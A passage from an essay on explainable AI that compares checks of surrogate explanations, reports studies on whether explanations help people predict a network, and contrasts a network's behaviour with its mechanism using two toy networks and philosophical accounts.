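Sullivan argues that the purpose of an explanation determines which errors are acceptable. A developer looking for faults can use an explanation that is probably right, since they can check a suspected fault with further queries. An applicant who wants to know the actual reason for a rejection needs more than the most probable one. Fleisher similarly argues that if a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, the decision must really have depended on income.

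In practice, the analyst has to choose a check that fits the question:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| What could this applicant change to get approved? | Query the network with the proposed change |
| Does race affect the network's estimates? | Change race alone for many applicants, and look for other inputs that could stand in for it |
| Where might the network have a fault? | Accept some false alarms, then query the network about each suspicion |
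| How will the network treat a new group of applicants? | Measure the surrogate's fidelity on inputs typical of that group |

A surrogate can pass one of these checks and fail another, so calling it a good explanation means little unless we specify the question it is meant to answer. This point weakens Rudin's claim that imperfect surrogates can't be trusted, but it also rules out giving the same list of coefficients to applicants, developers and regulators.

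### Whether people predict the network better

Fleisher treats understanding as partly an ability to use information about what causes a decision. Researchers can test a form of this ability by asking people to predict a model's outputs. They call a model simulatable if people can predict its outputs.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews or predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, the students studied examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and tried again. In the other test, they saw a case with its prediction and predicted the output for an altered version, first without and then with an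 explanation of the original prediction. The model was wrong in half the cases, so students couldn't succeed simply by guessing the true answer.

Before seeing explanations, the students were right 70.7 percent of the time on the census data and 62.7 percent on the reviews. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed afterwards, with both tests combined:

| Explanation | Census data | Film reviews |
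|---|---:|---:|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Similar examples, from a model that classifies by similarity | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| Small edits that reverse the prediction | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's gain on the census data was statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. With ten independent comparisons, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time, so this result needs confirmation. The combined explanations gave no clear benefit, although the students rated them among the best. The students' ratings also didn't predict how much an explanation helped with altered cases.

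These results don't show whether inaccurate explanations were to blame. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people graphs of values over time, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A highlighted region was supposed to mark the part that determined the class. Its overlap with the correct region was 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the class in 20 trials without feedback.

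Participants predicted less accurately when the explanations had 70 or 55 percent overlap than when they had full overlap, but reducing the overlap from 70 to 55 percent made no further difference. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. A small improvement in fidelity may therefore not improve people's understanding, although these explanations marked a region rather than giving coefficients or rules.

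Some participants also predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. In effect, they had formed a surrogate with high fidelity but the wrong inputs. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were perfect, so people given flawed explanations could not judge how well they understood the AI.

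Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can bypass the explanation and work out the answer from the case itself. A high score then doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

### Behaviour and mechanism

A person who can predict a network may still not know how it works. Consider two small networks that reproduce the test function's four outputs:

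- Multiplying network: x1 + ½·(x1 + x2)² − ½·(x1 − x2)²
- Lookup network: 3·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) − max(0, x1 − x2 − 1) − 3·max(0, x2 − x1 − 1) + max(0, −x1 − x2 − 1)

In the multiplying network, the two squares combine to give 2·x1·x2. The lookup network instead has four units, each of which returns 1 for one row of the table and 0 for the other three, and the unit's weight supplies the output for that row. If queries use only the four original inputs, every surrogate, curve and attribution is the same for both networks.

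If the inputs are yes-or-no facts, this doesn't matter for checking the decision rule. Four queries show which applicants the network approves and whether changing x2 would alter a decision. A regulator who asks only these questions gets complete answers without knowing how the network computes its decisions.

The mechanism matters when the network receives a new kind of input. Suppose the bank replaces the yes-or-no questions with scales. At (0.5, 0.5), the multiplying network returns 1 and the lookup network returns 0. As with networks A and B, the original four queries don't reveal this difference, but someone who had read the formulas could predict both outputs.

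The network's mechanism also matters for repair. Suppose an engineer wants to lower the output at (1, 1) from 3 to 2. In the lookup network, changing one weight from 3 to 2 does this without affecting the other three outputs. In the multiplying network, halving the weights of the two squares also does this, but it changes every other output by 1. The output at (−1, −1) falls from 1 to 0, so the network no longer approves applicants there. A surrogate can show the engineer which output needs correcting, but not which weights to change or what else the change will affect.

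### A theory of observable behaviour

In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues propose treating a description of a black box like a scientific theory. They draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that scientists can accept a theory if it fits everything they can observe, without believing its claims about things they can't. When two theories fit equally well, scientists can reasonably prefer the more useful one. By this standard, a surrogate of the test function doesn't have to show whether the network multiplies or looks up the answer.

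Müller and colleagues turn this idea into three requirements. The theory must agree with the results of every query so far, predict new results well enough for the user, and allow an algorithm to revise it when a result contradicts it. The first requirement is stricter than the usual tests, since a surrogate with an R² of 0.95 would fail it.

Their algorithm, CoBoT, builds a theory from boxes. Each box gives a range for every input it uses and the class the network assigns within those ranges. If a new query falls in a box with the wrong class, the algorithm splits that box into its individual cases and merges those it can without overlap. No box extends beyond the values in the queries. For the network that approves applicants at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a box around both approvals would also contain the two rejections. If every box uses both inputs, the theory therefore needs four separate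 boxes, which makes it no shorter than the table of outputs. It makes no prediction at untested points such as (0.5, 0.5).

Müller and colleagues also want the boxes to reflect the network's actual reasoning. They recognise that matching its outputs can't guarantee this, so they use a local explanation method to choose the inputs for each box. But if that method relies on queries, it can't distinguish the multiplying network from the lookup network on the four inputs either. It may also introduce the instability of local surrogates. The proposal explains what the network does more convincingly than how it does it.

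### From the network to the world

Scientists often explain a network because they want to learn about the system it predicts, such as a disease or a chemical reaction. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate network and a faithful explanation aren't enough for this. Accuracy shows that the network's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the network. Neither shows that the network reaches its predictions the way the real system produces its outcomes. The earlier weather model, for example, relies on wet ground.

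According to Oh and Jin, higher accuracy and fidelity can't show that an explanation of the network also explains the real system, because neither measure uses information about how that system works. A detailed account of the network's internal computations can't show this either, because it describes only the network. For example, knowing that a network multiplies two laboratory values wouldn't show that the disease combines them in the same way.

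Oh and Jin distinguish claims about how something actually works from claims about how it could work. An explanation of a network can suggest only how something could work. Scientists should take even that suggestion seriously only if it has outside support, which can come from existing theory, similar systems they already understand, or experiments. Few of the unexpected relationships in the stroke audit held in later patients, partly because the models had learned noise. Oh and Jin's argument applies even to a model without such errors.

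Oh and Jin's conclusion depends on what counts as outside support. If researchers test a network's predictions against a randomised trial, they learn something about causes as well as accuracy. This is consistent with Oh and Jin's argument, since they would count the trial as outside evidence. But it means that some tests of a model can also help justify claims about the world.

Simulations allow a more direct check because their rules are known. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, the study of residential segregation described earlier, fitted several kinds of surrogate to the simulation and compared their SHAP rankings of the inputs. The surrogates fell into two groups, with similar rankings within each group and less agreement between them. An analyst who had fitted only one kind would not have seen that the ranking depended on that choice.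 The paper concluded that most of these explanations described the surrogate and not the simulation, although it still considered surrogates useful overall.
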